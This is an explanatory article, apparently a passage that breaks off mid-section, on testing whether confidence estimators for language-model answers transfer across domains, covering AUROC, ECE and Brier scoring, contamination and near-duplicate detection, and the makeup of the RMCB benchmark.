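# Testing whether answer-confidence estimators transfer across reasoning domains: how to design held-out benchmarks

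## Confidence estimators and how they are scored

A confidence estimator estimates the probability that a language model's answer to a question is right. Wrong answers are usually as fluent as right ones, so these estimates help readers decide which answers to check. A hospital that asks a model ten thousand questions about patient records cannot have a clinician recheck every answer, but it can have one recheck the thousand with the lowest confidence. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) argues that if nobody can trust the confidence estimates, somebody has to review every output by hand, which removes the main benefit of automation.

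Developers train many confidence estimators on questions with known answers. They have the model answer the questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit the estimator to the marks. Users then apply the estimator to their own questions, which can be very different. For example, an estimator trained on school mathematics and trivia may be used to decide which answers about contract law need checking. If its probabilities are worthless there, users check sound answers and let bad ones through, and they get no warning because nobody has marked the new answers. Transfer is how well an estimator keeps its quality on questions unlike those it was trained on. Researchers measure it with benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers) that share no data with the training set.

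### Inputs, output and correctness labels

The answering model is the language model whose answers the estimator judges. The estimator outputs a single number p between 0 and 1. Some estimators use only the question, some use the question and the final answer, and others also use the reasoning text, which is the intermediate working that a reasoning model writes before it answers. An estimator with deeper access to the answering model can use token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it produced, or internal activations, which are the lists of numbers the network computes at each layer to produce the next token. Companies that sell their models through a text interface often withhold both.

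Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, write the general case as P(correct | q, r, r̂), where q is the question, r the full response and r̂ the final answer inside it. They trained estimators with and without each part and found that every part helped, including the wording of the response. They also found little advantage in having a model judge itself. After training, Llama3-70B predicted whether it would get an exam question right with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B, an unrelated model, predicted whether Llama would get it right with 78.2% accuracy.

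Training and scoring both need a correctness label for each answer, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For multiple-choice questions, a program can compare the chosen letter with the key. For open-ended answers, which are harder to mark, Khanmohammadi and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5-nano, decide whether an answer meant the same as the reference. Citing earlier work, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that changing how answers are marked can substantially reorder the estimators being compared.

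A label also applies to one answer, not to the question. Most models choose tokens partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore separate the chance that a particular answer is right from the share of right answers the model would give if asked the question repeatedly. They estimated that share from 100 samples per question. Khanmohammadi and colleagues switched the randomness off, so each question has one answer and one label per model.

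### Five families

Stated confidence is the estimator that takes the least compute. The user asks the model for an answer and a percentage, then divides the percentage by 100 to get p. This works with any model that returns text, though models tend to give high, round figures (Lin, Lan and colleagues, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, 2026). Confidence can also be estimated from the wording of an answer. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 80 models and found that having a second model rate hedges such as "probably" gave better results than using the percentages.

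Measuring agreement between repeated samples takes more compute. The user asks the model the same question several times and uses the share of answers that agree as the confidence, so seven matching answers out of ten give 0.7. Answers should be matched by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Ten samples require generating ten full answers, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens for each.

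Token probabilities from a single run can be used to estimate confidence. For a multiple-choice question, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) takes the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescales them to sum to 1, and uses the largest as the confidence. For a longer answer of n tokens, Tao and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n), so that an answer does not get a lower score just for being longer. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.71. A variant called P(True) shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is right, and uses the probability of the token "yes" or "true" as the confidence.

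A probe is a small classifier that takes the answering model's activations as input. The usual linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The probe in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code, to predict whether the code will pass its unit tests. It reached an AUROC of 0.881, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so a classifier can do better than guessing by using cues that have little to do with whether the model knows how to solve the problem.

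The largest estimators are separate language models fine-tuned to predict whether an answer is correct. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on roughly 10,000 labelled answers to output "yes" or "no", and used the probability of "yes" as the confidence.

Probes and fine-tuned correctness models learn from answers labelled for correctness, so they can overfit to the domain those answers came from and transfer poorly to other domains. Stated confidence, agreement and token probabilities need no labels in their basic form, so they cannot overfit in this way, though they may still work better on some subjects than on others.

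A method that uses a model's stated confidence can easily become a trained one. Yang and colleagues recalibrated stated confidence with isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing curve from the stated figures to the observed results. For the model Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, this cut the mean squared error from 0.467 to 0.027, but they point out that it also made the method a trained one. Developers can also train the confidence statements themselves. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that fine-tunes a model on confidence targets drawn from its own sampled answers, then applies reinforcement learning that rewards accurate confidence. Anyone designing a transfer test has to find out whether a "label-free" percentage has been recalibrated or trained in these ways.

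### Three scores on ten answers

An estimator can be good at discrimination, which means ranking right answers above wrong ones, and at calibration, which means giving probabilities that match the observed share of right answers. If an estimator is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives a confidence of 0.8 are right. The table below shows invented data for ten answers, six of them right, and three estimators named for what they do.

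| Answer | Label | Mixed | Sorted | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 2 | right | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 3 | right | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 5 | right | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 6 | right | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 8 | right | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

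AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / (number right × number wrong)

Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Mixed scores the right answer higher in 13 pairs, ties in 7 and scores the wrong answer higher in 4. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is (13 + 3.5) / 24 = 0.69. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it.

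The expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration. The analyst sorts answers into groups k of similar confidence, usually ten bands of equal width, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) × |confidenceₖ − accuracyₖ|

At a confidence of 0.90, Mixed has four answers and three are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. At 0.70 two of three are right, and at 0.30 one of three is right, so both gaps are 0.033. Weighting each gap by its share of the ten answers gives an ECE of 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.033 + 0.3 × 0.033 = 0.08.

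Glenn Brier published the third measure in 1950, for weather forecasts. The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the probability pᵢ and the label yᵢ:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

For Mixed, the squares sum to 2.18, so the score is 0.218. The one wrong answer at 0.90 contributes 0.81 to that sum, more than a third. Lower scores are better. If an answer has a true chance q of being right, the expected score for reporting p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when the reported confidence equals the true chance, p = q. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

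| Estimator | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.218 |
| Sorted | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.326 |
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.240 |

The Sorted estimator ranks answers perfectly because it gives every right answer a confidence of 0.95 and every wrong one 0.90. However, its mean confidence is 0.93, while only 60% of the answers are right. The Constant estimator gives every answer the base rate, which is the share of questions the answering model gets right, so it is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

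Which defect matters depends on how the user uses the confidence scores. Someone who has time to check only four answers, starting with the lowest score, finds all four errors with Sorted but an average of 1.6 with Constant. Someone who checks every answer scored below 0.8 finds no errors with Sorted and has to check all ten answers with Constant. The Brier score ranks Constant above Sorted, even though Sorted is better for the person who can check only four answers.

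Allan Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score explains that result. The score equals a calibration penalty, minus a credit for separating answers into groups with different accuracy, plus a term that depends only on the base rate. For a base rate of 0.6, that term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Constant has no penalty and no credit, so it scores 0.24. Sorted gets the full credit of 0.24, which cancels the base-rate term, but its penalty is 0.326, so it scores 0.326. With a few labels, an analyst could remove Sorted's penalty by mapping 0.95 to 1 and 0.90 to 0, which would make it a flawless estimator. No such mapping would help Constant, because it gives every answer the same confidence.

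The table also shows a weakness of the ECE, which is that the score depends on the choice of bands. With ten bands, 0.90 and 0.95 fall in the same band, and Sorted has an ECE of 0.33. With twenty bands, they fall in separate bands, and the same ten answers give an ECE of 0.39. Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of bands can change which method scores best, so an ECE is hard to interpret unless the bands are reported with it.

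Real estimators too often behave like Sorted, ranking problems usefully but assigning poorly calibrated probabilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and assign a probability to each before trying. On the 87 problems that passed an audit, its mean probability was 0.617, but it solved only nine (10%). The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 obtained by assigning 0.5 to every problem. Yet the AUROC was 0.714, and the solve rate on the 17 problems with a probability of 0.75 or more was over three times that on the other 70. The AUROC is imprecise because there were only nine successes, but the miscalibration is not in doubt.

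Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that tuning estimators for AUROC alone often ruined their calibration, so they maximised 0.6 × AUROC + 0.4 × (1 − ECE) instead. Training on labels from the same dataset as the test questions improves calibration greatly. Xiao and colleagues tested estimators on Llama3.1-8B's answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam set spanning 57 subjects. P(True), with no training, had an AUROC of 0.807 and an ECE of 0.219, while their fine-tuned model had an AUROC of 0.857 and an ECE of 0.017. The test questions were new, but they came from the same exam set as the training questions.

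### How overconfident reasoning models are

Stated confidence is the only signal that many commercial models offer, and most recent studies find it too high. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, and found that they often stated confidence above 85% in wrong answers. More reasoning improved calibration where it also raised accuracy, but on SimpleQA accuracy barely changed and calibration error grew.

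Other results are more favorable to reasoning models. Tao and colleagues found that reasoning cut the proportion of highly overconfident predictions by more than 20%. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, reported an average ECE of 0.037 for reasoning models and 0.150 for ordinary chat models on a lifespan-prediction task. These findings are compatible with those of Mei and colleagues because the comparisons differ. Reasoning models seem better calibrated than chat models but still too confident on questions that extra reasoning does not help them solve.

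The direction of the error also varies. Michael and colleagues found that models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy across all question sets, but were underconfident on easy sets such as SciQ, a collection of science trivia. On the hardest lifespan questions, the models gave 34% confidence when the true chance was about 10%. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar spread between models. Five of 15 had a worse Brier score than they would have had by guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence on four-option questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four question types. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) used a small chart-reading quiz, on which Gemini-3.1-Pro averaged 98% confidence and 84% accuracy, and Fable 5 averaged 89% confidence and 97% accuracy.

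A calibration figure describes a model on a particular set of questions. The four models that Mei and colleagues tested were well calibrated on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, an older set of school science questions, but poorly calibrated on SimpleQA and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A user who had tested them only on MMLU would have been wrong to trust their confidence percentages on graduate-level science.

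## What "held out" and "same domain" mean

Researchers usually call a confidence estimator's test set held out if the estimator did not train on it. The term does not specify how similar the test questions are to the training questions, or whether they cover the same domain. They may be new questions from the same exam paper, or questions on another subject in another format. Knowing whether the two sets come from the same dataset is not enough to tell whether they share a domain, because a new dataset can cover a familiar subject and two halves of one dataset can cover different subjects.

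### Levels of separation

At a minimum, "held out" means that no question appears in both the training and test sets, since an estimator can memorise the correctness label of a repeated question. The usual check uses a hash, a short code computed from a text that is almost never the same for two different texts. A program puts each question in lower case, strips extra spaces and punctuation, computes the hash and looks for hashes that occur in both sets. This works only if every dataset goes through the same function. RMCB, a benchmark published by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, uses a hash to identify each question, but the function differs from dataset to dataset, so the same question could have different identifiers in two datasets.

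Shared questions are easiest to miss when researchers combine work from different teams. MATH is a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems, and RMCB's test set includes all 5,000 problems from MATH's original test set. Yang and colleagues used a later split that keeps only 500 of those 5,000 for testing, known as MATH-500, and moves the rest to the training set. A probe trained on their split would have been trained on 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH questions in RMCB's test set, even though each team kept its own training and test sets separate.

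Hashes do not catch near-duplicates, which are questions that differ in wording but need the same solution. Developers usually look for these with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. *MixtureVitae* (2025), a paper on an open training dataset, describes a typical procedure. The developers put the benchmark text in lower case, removed common words, cut the rest into runs of 13 tokens, deleted runs that held only exam instructions or formatting, and searched the training data for the remaining runs. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes a search that used runs of eight tokens and acknowledges that it will not find a paraphrased or translated question.

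For example, the question "A shop sells 12 pens for 18 dollars. How much do 20 pens cost?" can be reworded as "If a dozen pens cost $18, what is the price of twenty?" The answer to both is 30 dollars, but the longest run of words they share is "pens cost", so a search for shared runs of eight or 13 words does not match them.

N-gram searches also raise false alarms. In RMCB, the same 35-word instruction about answering finance questions precedes every question from TAT-QA, a training set, and FinQA, a test set. A search that included the instruction would match every TAT-QA question with every FinQA question, so it is better to compare the questions alone. *MixtureVitae* dropped any run of words that occurs in both the training and test splits of a benchmark. That makes sense for finding leaked test questions, but it would be a mistake here because an estimator may have trained on that training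 split, in which case the dropped runs are the overlap that matters.

Rewordings are easier to find with embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings usually get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used this measure to search the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for duplicates of programming problems. Of the pairs they sampled with a similarity above 0.8, 60–85% were real duplicates, compared with almost none at the low end of the sample. Because similarity only identifies candidates,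 the researchers had a language model judge each pair.

Standard methods missed nearly all the duplicates that the search found. The best single method removed 6.5% of the duplicates of CodeForces, a set of competition problems. All the methods together removed 0.6% of the duplicates of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. For the search, embedding 260 gigabytes of text took about two days on eight high-end graphics processors. An estimator benchmark is far smaller, so there is little reason to skip this check. RMCB's 10,000 training questions and 51,951 test questions make about 520 million pairs, which one graphics processor can compare within minutes.

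Distinct questions can still come from the same exam board, textbook or website. Such questions tend to cover the same topics at the same difficulty, so an estimator can learn how often the answering model is right on one board's questions, which helps little with another board's. Comparing question texts does not reveal a shared source, so somebody has to read each dataset's documentation. RMCB's two medical sets look separate, because MedQA, a training set, comes from medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, while MedMCQA, a test set, comes from Indian entrance exams. The two financial sets are harder to judge, because both draw on companies' financial reports and some companies may be in both. Comparing the company names and years in each set would show whether they overlap.

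A new dataset can also reuse tasks from a familiar source. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on part of LiveBench, which includes a harder version of Web of Lies, a puzzle from the older collection BIG-Bench Hard. An estimator trained on BIG-Bench Hard would already have been trained on an easier version of that puzzle, even if LiveBench itself was new to it.

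The prompt template is the fixed text around a question, and the answer format is what the model has to produce, such as a letter or a number. The format affects the chance of a right answer: a blind guess is right half the time on a yes/no question, a quarter of the time with four options, and almost never when the answer is a number. An estimator can pick up these rates without learning anything about errors. In RMCB, the training set GSM8K (school word problems) and the test set MATH share the same bare template, while ARC and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, both list lettered options in the same way. To check whether an estimator relies on the template, a tester can put the test questions in a new one, collect new answers and labels, and score the estimator again. A large drop in the score suggests that it does.

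Testers can also hold out categories of questions. For example, leaving geometry, one of the seven subjects in MATH, out of the training data tests whether an estimator has learned more than the share of right answers in each subject. Checking for overlap by comparing category names is often difficult because the names don't match across datasets. In Khanmohammadi and colleagues' data, the category field holds the exam step for MedQA, the exam programme for ARC and the type of answer for TAT-QA. Five of the ten training sets have no categories. Removing all the geometry would first require labelling the questions, by hand or with a language model.

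Even when whole categories are left out, questions from one dataset have much in common, such as who wrote them and how they were chosen. Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much this can matter for answering questions, though not for estimating confidence. They trained Olmo 3 on worked solutions to half of a benchmark and then tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories, training on 125 questions raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on both halves. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the training half and 6.5 on the other. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve, but they point out that these benchmarks were weak tests. Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the one for MuSR, and the one for ZebraLogic was a science exam. Still, if estimators behave the same way, a random split of one dataset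 will overstate how well an estimator does on a new dataset, even when no two questions are alike.

A new dataset can still overlap with the training data in other ways. FinQA and TAT-QA are different datasets, but in RMCB they share a template and possibly some companies. A careful description of a test set therefore covers the other levels of separation, as well as whether any datasets are shared.

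### Questions the answering model has memorised

All these checks compare the estimator's training data with its test data. But the answering model has its own training data, which usually includes a large part of the public web, where many benchmark questions appear with their answers. Because of this overlap, which researchers call contamination, the answering model can have been trained on a question that is new to the estimator.

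Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete questions. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model completed any of the LiveMathBench questions released after the Qwen model. On the AIME, an American competition with 30 questions a year, the Qwen model completed 20% of the 2024 questions and none of the 2025 ones. RMCB's MATH questions include all of MATH-500, and three of its six answering models come from the Qwen family, including QwQ-32B, which is built on Qwen2.5. Some of the right answers in RMCB's MATH results may well be recalled.

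Developers try to remove benchmark questions from training data. The *K2-Horizon* team searched for questions from 208 benchmarks and removed the matches for the 18 on which it reports results. At most 0.026% of documents in any part of the data matched. Contamination could still affect results, because the search misses rewordings and a few documents can be enough to raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about four in 10,000 training items duplicate a benchmark question in substance. When they trained models on duplicates at that rate, accuracy on other MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points. They also found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test questions, word for word, in one of Olmo 3's training sets, an error that its developers have since fixed.

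They could inspect Olmo 3's training data because it is public. Outsiders can't do this for most models, so researchers rely on the model's behaviour. *LogitTrace* (2025) defines a text as memorised if, after some prompt, the model gives it a high average log-probability per token and ranks it above every alternative by a set margin. Under this definition, a memorised answer has high token probabilities, which many confidence estimators take as input. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) likewise describes "peaked" outputs, in which a model gives a memorised continuation very high probability.

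Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, turned the link with confidence into a test. For each question they measured P(True) once with the original wording (c) and once with a rewording (c′). With d = c − c′ for each of n questions, d̄ the mean of these differences and s their standard deviation, the test statistic is

t = d̄ / (s / √n)

For example, with 400 questions, a mean difference of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.20, t = 0.02 / (0.20 / 20) = 2.0. Chance alone would produce a value that high only about 2% of the time. To see whether the test works, they fine-tuned two models on the answers to 1,000 questions from a dataset published after both models. The models were then significantly more confident on the original wording of those questions, but not on 400 others from the same dataset. *MMBench-Live* (2026) applied the test to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, and found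 a smaller gap on a regularly refreshed benchmark than on the older version.

A gap between wordings does not prove contamination, though. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models often fail on the original question and succeed on a paraphrase, which memorisation cannot explain, so some of the apparent contamination may be sensitivity to wording. CoDeC, which *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses to audit its datasets, requires no rewording but does need access to token probabilities. It computes the average log-probability of a question's tokens with the question alone, and again with several other questions from the dataset placed before it. The extra questions usually raise the average if the dataset is new to the model, and lower it if the model has memorised the dataset.

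There is little evidence that memorisation makes models overconfident. High confidence in a memorised answer is justified if the answer is right. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) added 50 questions from each of five benchmarks to the training text and trained models that differed only in how strongly the training rewarded confident predictions. With a stronger reward, accuracy rose on the added questions but barely changed on the other 950 from each benchmark, and the ECE did not get worse. Michael and colleagues checked the answers to their lifespan questions for signs of memorised actuarial tables. The models were still overconfident on the 4,188 answers without such signs.

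For a transfer test, the bigger problem is discrimination. Suppose a test set has 100 memorised questions, of which the answering model gets 95 right, and 100 new ones, of which it gets 50 right. An estimator gives every memorised question 0.95 and every new one 0.50. Its calibration is perfect. There are 145 right answers and 55 wrong ones, so 7,975 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 4,750 pairs and ties in 2,975:

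AUROC = (4,750 + ½ × 2,975) / 7,975 = 0.78

This would be among the better results in the field, but the estimator cannot separate correct answers from incorrect ones within either group. The estimator's AUROC would be 0.5 on a company's private documents, where the model has memorised nothing.

Testers can limit the problem by separately scoring questions published after the answering model's training data ended. Wu and colleagues also recommend testing models from several families. They generated random arithmetic problems so that no model could have seen them. Qwen2.5's accuracy on these problems fell steadily as the number of steps grew. However, random arithmetic covers very little of mathematics.

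Splitting by date can also change the share of answers that the model recalls instead of working out. Yang and colleagues trained probes on AIME questions from 1983 to 2023 and tested them on questions from 2024 to 2026. The older questions have been online for longer, so the training set may contain many recalled answers and the test set few. If a probe does worse on the later questions, the cause may be this difference in recall rather than the new questions themselves.

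### Subject, skill or distance

There is no agreed definition of a domain. Most benchmarks use subject labels such as mathematics or law, which require no extra work and mean something to users. Researchers can instead group questions by the skill they require, such as recalling a fact or doing a calculation. These groups are closer to the reasons a model makes mistakes, but someone has to decide what the skills are, and many questions need several. Researchers can also avoid labels and measure how similar two datasets are, for instance by the average cosine similarity between their questions.

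FinQA is a good test of these definitions because it is finance by subject but mostly arithmetic by skill. Financial experts wrote its questions about the earnings reports of S&P 500 companies, and the worked solution to each question is a small arithmetic program. For example, "divide(100, 100), divide(3.8, #0)" means dividing 100 by 100 and then dividing 3.8 by the result. The model first has to find the figures in a table or text. FinQA has more in common with GSM8K, where the problems also take a series of elementary calculations, than with TAT-QA, the other benchmark labeled as finance. In the TAT-QA questions that Khanmohammadi and colleagues selected, 41% of the answers need arithmetic, and 56% are one or more pieces of text copied from the report.

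Whether domains are defined by subject or by skill changes what a result means. If an estimator trained only on GSM8K does well on FinQA, it has transferred from mathematics to finance by subject, but only from one set of short calculations to another by skill. Both descriptions are correct, but a bank that read only the first might use the estimator on questions about loan covenants, which may not involve any calculation.

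Legal questions cause the opposite problem. ReClor consists of reading problems from the LSAT and the GMAT, the admission tests for American law schools and for business schools. RMCB sensibly files it under general reasoning, because its questions ask the reader to follow an argument or find its flaw and need no knowledge of law. Yet RMCB's legal test set, drawn from LegalBench, contains similar puzzles. Two of its tasks, with 300 questions each, concern diversity jurisdiction, a ground on which American federal courts can hear a case. The prompt states the rule that the two sides must come from different states and more than $75,000 must be at stake. The model only has to check whether the facts meet both conditions, which makes this a short logic problem on a legal subject. The legal training set, LEXam, consists of university law exams, and many of its questions do require knowledge of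 statutes and cases.

Measuring embedding distance would not settle these cases. FinQA would probably come out close to TAT-QA, because RMCB turned the financial tables in both sets into sentences by the same method, and embeddings reflect wording as well as content. Embeddings can also miss difficulty. When Spiesberger and colleagues searched for the nearest neighbours of ZebraLogic puzzles, most of the non-duplicate matches were much easier puzzles of the same type. An answering model could get nearly all the easy puzzles right and nearly all the hard ones wrong, which is a large difference for a confidence estimator. Embedding distance also has no natural cutoff between domains, and it changes with the embedding model.

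Subject labels seem the best default for defining domains, because a tester can fix them before seeing any results and users can tell which label fits their own questions. But they are too coarse to use alone, and a claim of transfer to a new domain is much stronger if the questions also require a new skill.

### The trouble with "general"

Researchers often label datasets with no single subject "general", as RMCB does with MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro has 11,987 questions in 14 categories, including mathematics (1,351 questions), law (1,080), health (807) and business (788). Khanmohammadi and colleagues' training data include mathematical, legal, medical and financial sets, so these 4,026 questions, or 34% of MMLU-Pro, are on subjects the estimators were trained on. The match is loose for business, which is broader than finance. But the training data also include three sets of school science questions,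 and adding physics, chemistry and biology brings the overlap to 7,164 questions, or 60%.

An average over the whole set can therefore hide a failure. Suppose an estimator has a Brier score of 0.15 on the 4,026 questions and 0.25 on the other 7,961. Its overall score is

(4,026 × 0.15 + 7,961 × 0.25) / 11,987 = 0.216

On the unfamiliar subjects, the estimator scores 0.25, which is no better than answering 0.5 every time, even though the combined result looks like modest success on a general test. A tester can avoid this problem by scoring each of MMLU-Pro's labeled categories separately.

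The label can also make questions look in-domain when their subject matter is new. Six of RMCB's ten training sets share MMLU-Pro's "general" label, but they contain school science, everyday common sense and logic problems, which give an estimator little preparation for MMLU-Pro's 969 engineering questions.

### Three kinds of test

If a domain is a subject area, most transfer experiments use one or more of the tests in this table. The examples are for a probe that Yang and colleagues trained on GSM8K.

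| Test | Test questions | Example | Term in Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | New questions from a training dataset | GSM8K test questions | In-domain, in-distribution |
| Same-domain | A new dataset on a subject in the training data | MATH | In-domain, out-of-distribution |
| Out-of-domain | A dataset on a subject not in the training data | TriviaQA (trivia questions) | Out-of-domain |

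Yang and colleagues draw the distinction clearly, but one of their three domains, "general exams", is a type of test rather than a subject. It contains MMLU and GPQA. MMLU has several mathematics sections, so it is not a pure out-of-domain test for a probe trained on mathematics. Zeng and colleagues put GPQA under scientific reasoning instead. Moving from MMLU to GPQA stays within one domain in Yang's scheme, but would probably count as a move from general knowledge to science in Zeng's.

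Zeng and colleagues also use the term "domain mismatch", but with a different meaning. They took models that developers had trained with reinforcement learning on code or mathematics, and tested the models' stated confidence on other subjects. Their study had no separately trained estimator, so the mismatch was between the answering model's training domain and the test subjects.

Other papers use these terms loosely. Khanmohammadi and colleagues write that their test sets cover both in-domain and out-of-domain settings, but also that they span the same high-level domains as the training data. By subject, MATH, FinQA, MedMCQA and LegalBench are all same-domain tests. Only parts of MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard could count as out-of-domain, and the reader has to pick those out by category. "In-domain" causes the most confusion, because some researchers use it for new questions from a training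 dataset and others for a new dataset on the same subject. Readers can usually tell which is meant only by comparing the lists of training and test datasets.

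## RMCB: new datasets in familiar domains

RMCB mostly tests whether a confidence estimator still works on a new dataset in a subject it was trained on. Khanmohammadi and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets for training and 51,951 questions from six other datasets for testing. Six reasoning models with 4 to 33 billion parameters answered all the questions. After removing failed outputs, the researchers had 347,496 traces, each with a model's reasoning, its final answer and a correctness label. For each model, they trained a separate set of estimators on its answers to the training questions and scored them on its answers to the test questions.

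The table groups the datasets by RMCB's subject labels. Each percentage is the share of answers that Qwen3-8B, one of the six models, got right.

| Domain | Training set | Right | Test set | Test questions | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 97% | MATH | 5,000 | 94% |
| Finance | TAT-QA | 66% | FinQA | 1,138 | 37% |
| Medicine | MedQA | 78% | MedMCQA | 6,150 | 28% |
| Law | LEXam | 46% | LegalBench | 21,167 | 68% |
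| General | Six sets | 88% | MMLU-Pro | 11,987 | 77% |
| General | Same six sets | 88% | BIG-Bench Hard | 6,509 | 82% |

### How similar the pairs are

The finance datasets, FinQA and TAT-QA, look like the closest pair because they share a template and a type of source. But FinQA is mostly arithmetic, and Qwen3-8B does much worse on it than on TAT-QA.

GSM8K and MATH also share a template, but MATH is much more advanced. Only 871 of the 5,000 MATH problems are prealgebra, the subject closest to GSM8K, while 1,989 are intermediate algebra, precalculus or number theory.

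GSM8K also gives an estimator very few errors to learn from. Qwen3-8B got only 24 of its 956 usable GSM8K answers wrong, while LEXam supplied 344 wrong answers, or 22% of all the errors in the training data for Qwen3-8B's estimators. Khanmohammadi and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training answers for tuning, so these estimators learned from about 19 wrong answers to mathematics problems, and almost all the mathematics answers they saw were correct. The estimators were then tested on MATH, where Qwen3-8B got 262 answers wrong.

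Both medical sets consist of multiple-choice exam questions, but of different kinds. Many MedQA questions describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or treatment. MedMCQA questions average under 13 tokens (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022), which leaves little room for a case history. One question in the copy on Hugging Face, where RMCB gets the dataset, asks which vitamin comes only from animal sources. Dentistry is the largest subject in the MedMCQA test set, with 1,203 questions.

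The two legal datasets have the least in common. LEXam comes from 340 real law exams, and 58% of the training sample belongs to courses on Swiss law. For its open questions, the prompt requires a structured legal analysis that cites the exact provision, down to the subsection. Khanmohammadi and colleagues sampled 15 of LegalBench's 162 short tasks. All but 178 of the 21,167 questions in their sample need only a yes or a no. The largest task, with 9,306 questions, covers countries' citizenship rules as of 1 January 2020. In the second largest, the model decides whether an online post is about a housing problem.

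An estimator can learn from LEXam what a weak legal argument looks like, or that answers that cite a statute vaguely are less reliable. Neither helps much in judging whether a model has correctly recognised a post about rent.

Some of the 27 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, such as working out the order of objects from a list of clues, resemble the logic problems in LogiQA and ReClor, two of the general training sets. Others, such as sorting words alphabetically or completing a sequence of brackets, have no counterpart in training.

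### What the estimators achieved

Khanmohammadi and colleagues divided each reasoning trace into steps, starting a new one wherever the model wrote a word like "wait" or "alternatively", which suggests that it is checking its work or changing its approach. GPT-5-nano then graded each step as well as the final answer, so some estimators could also learn from intermediate results.

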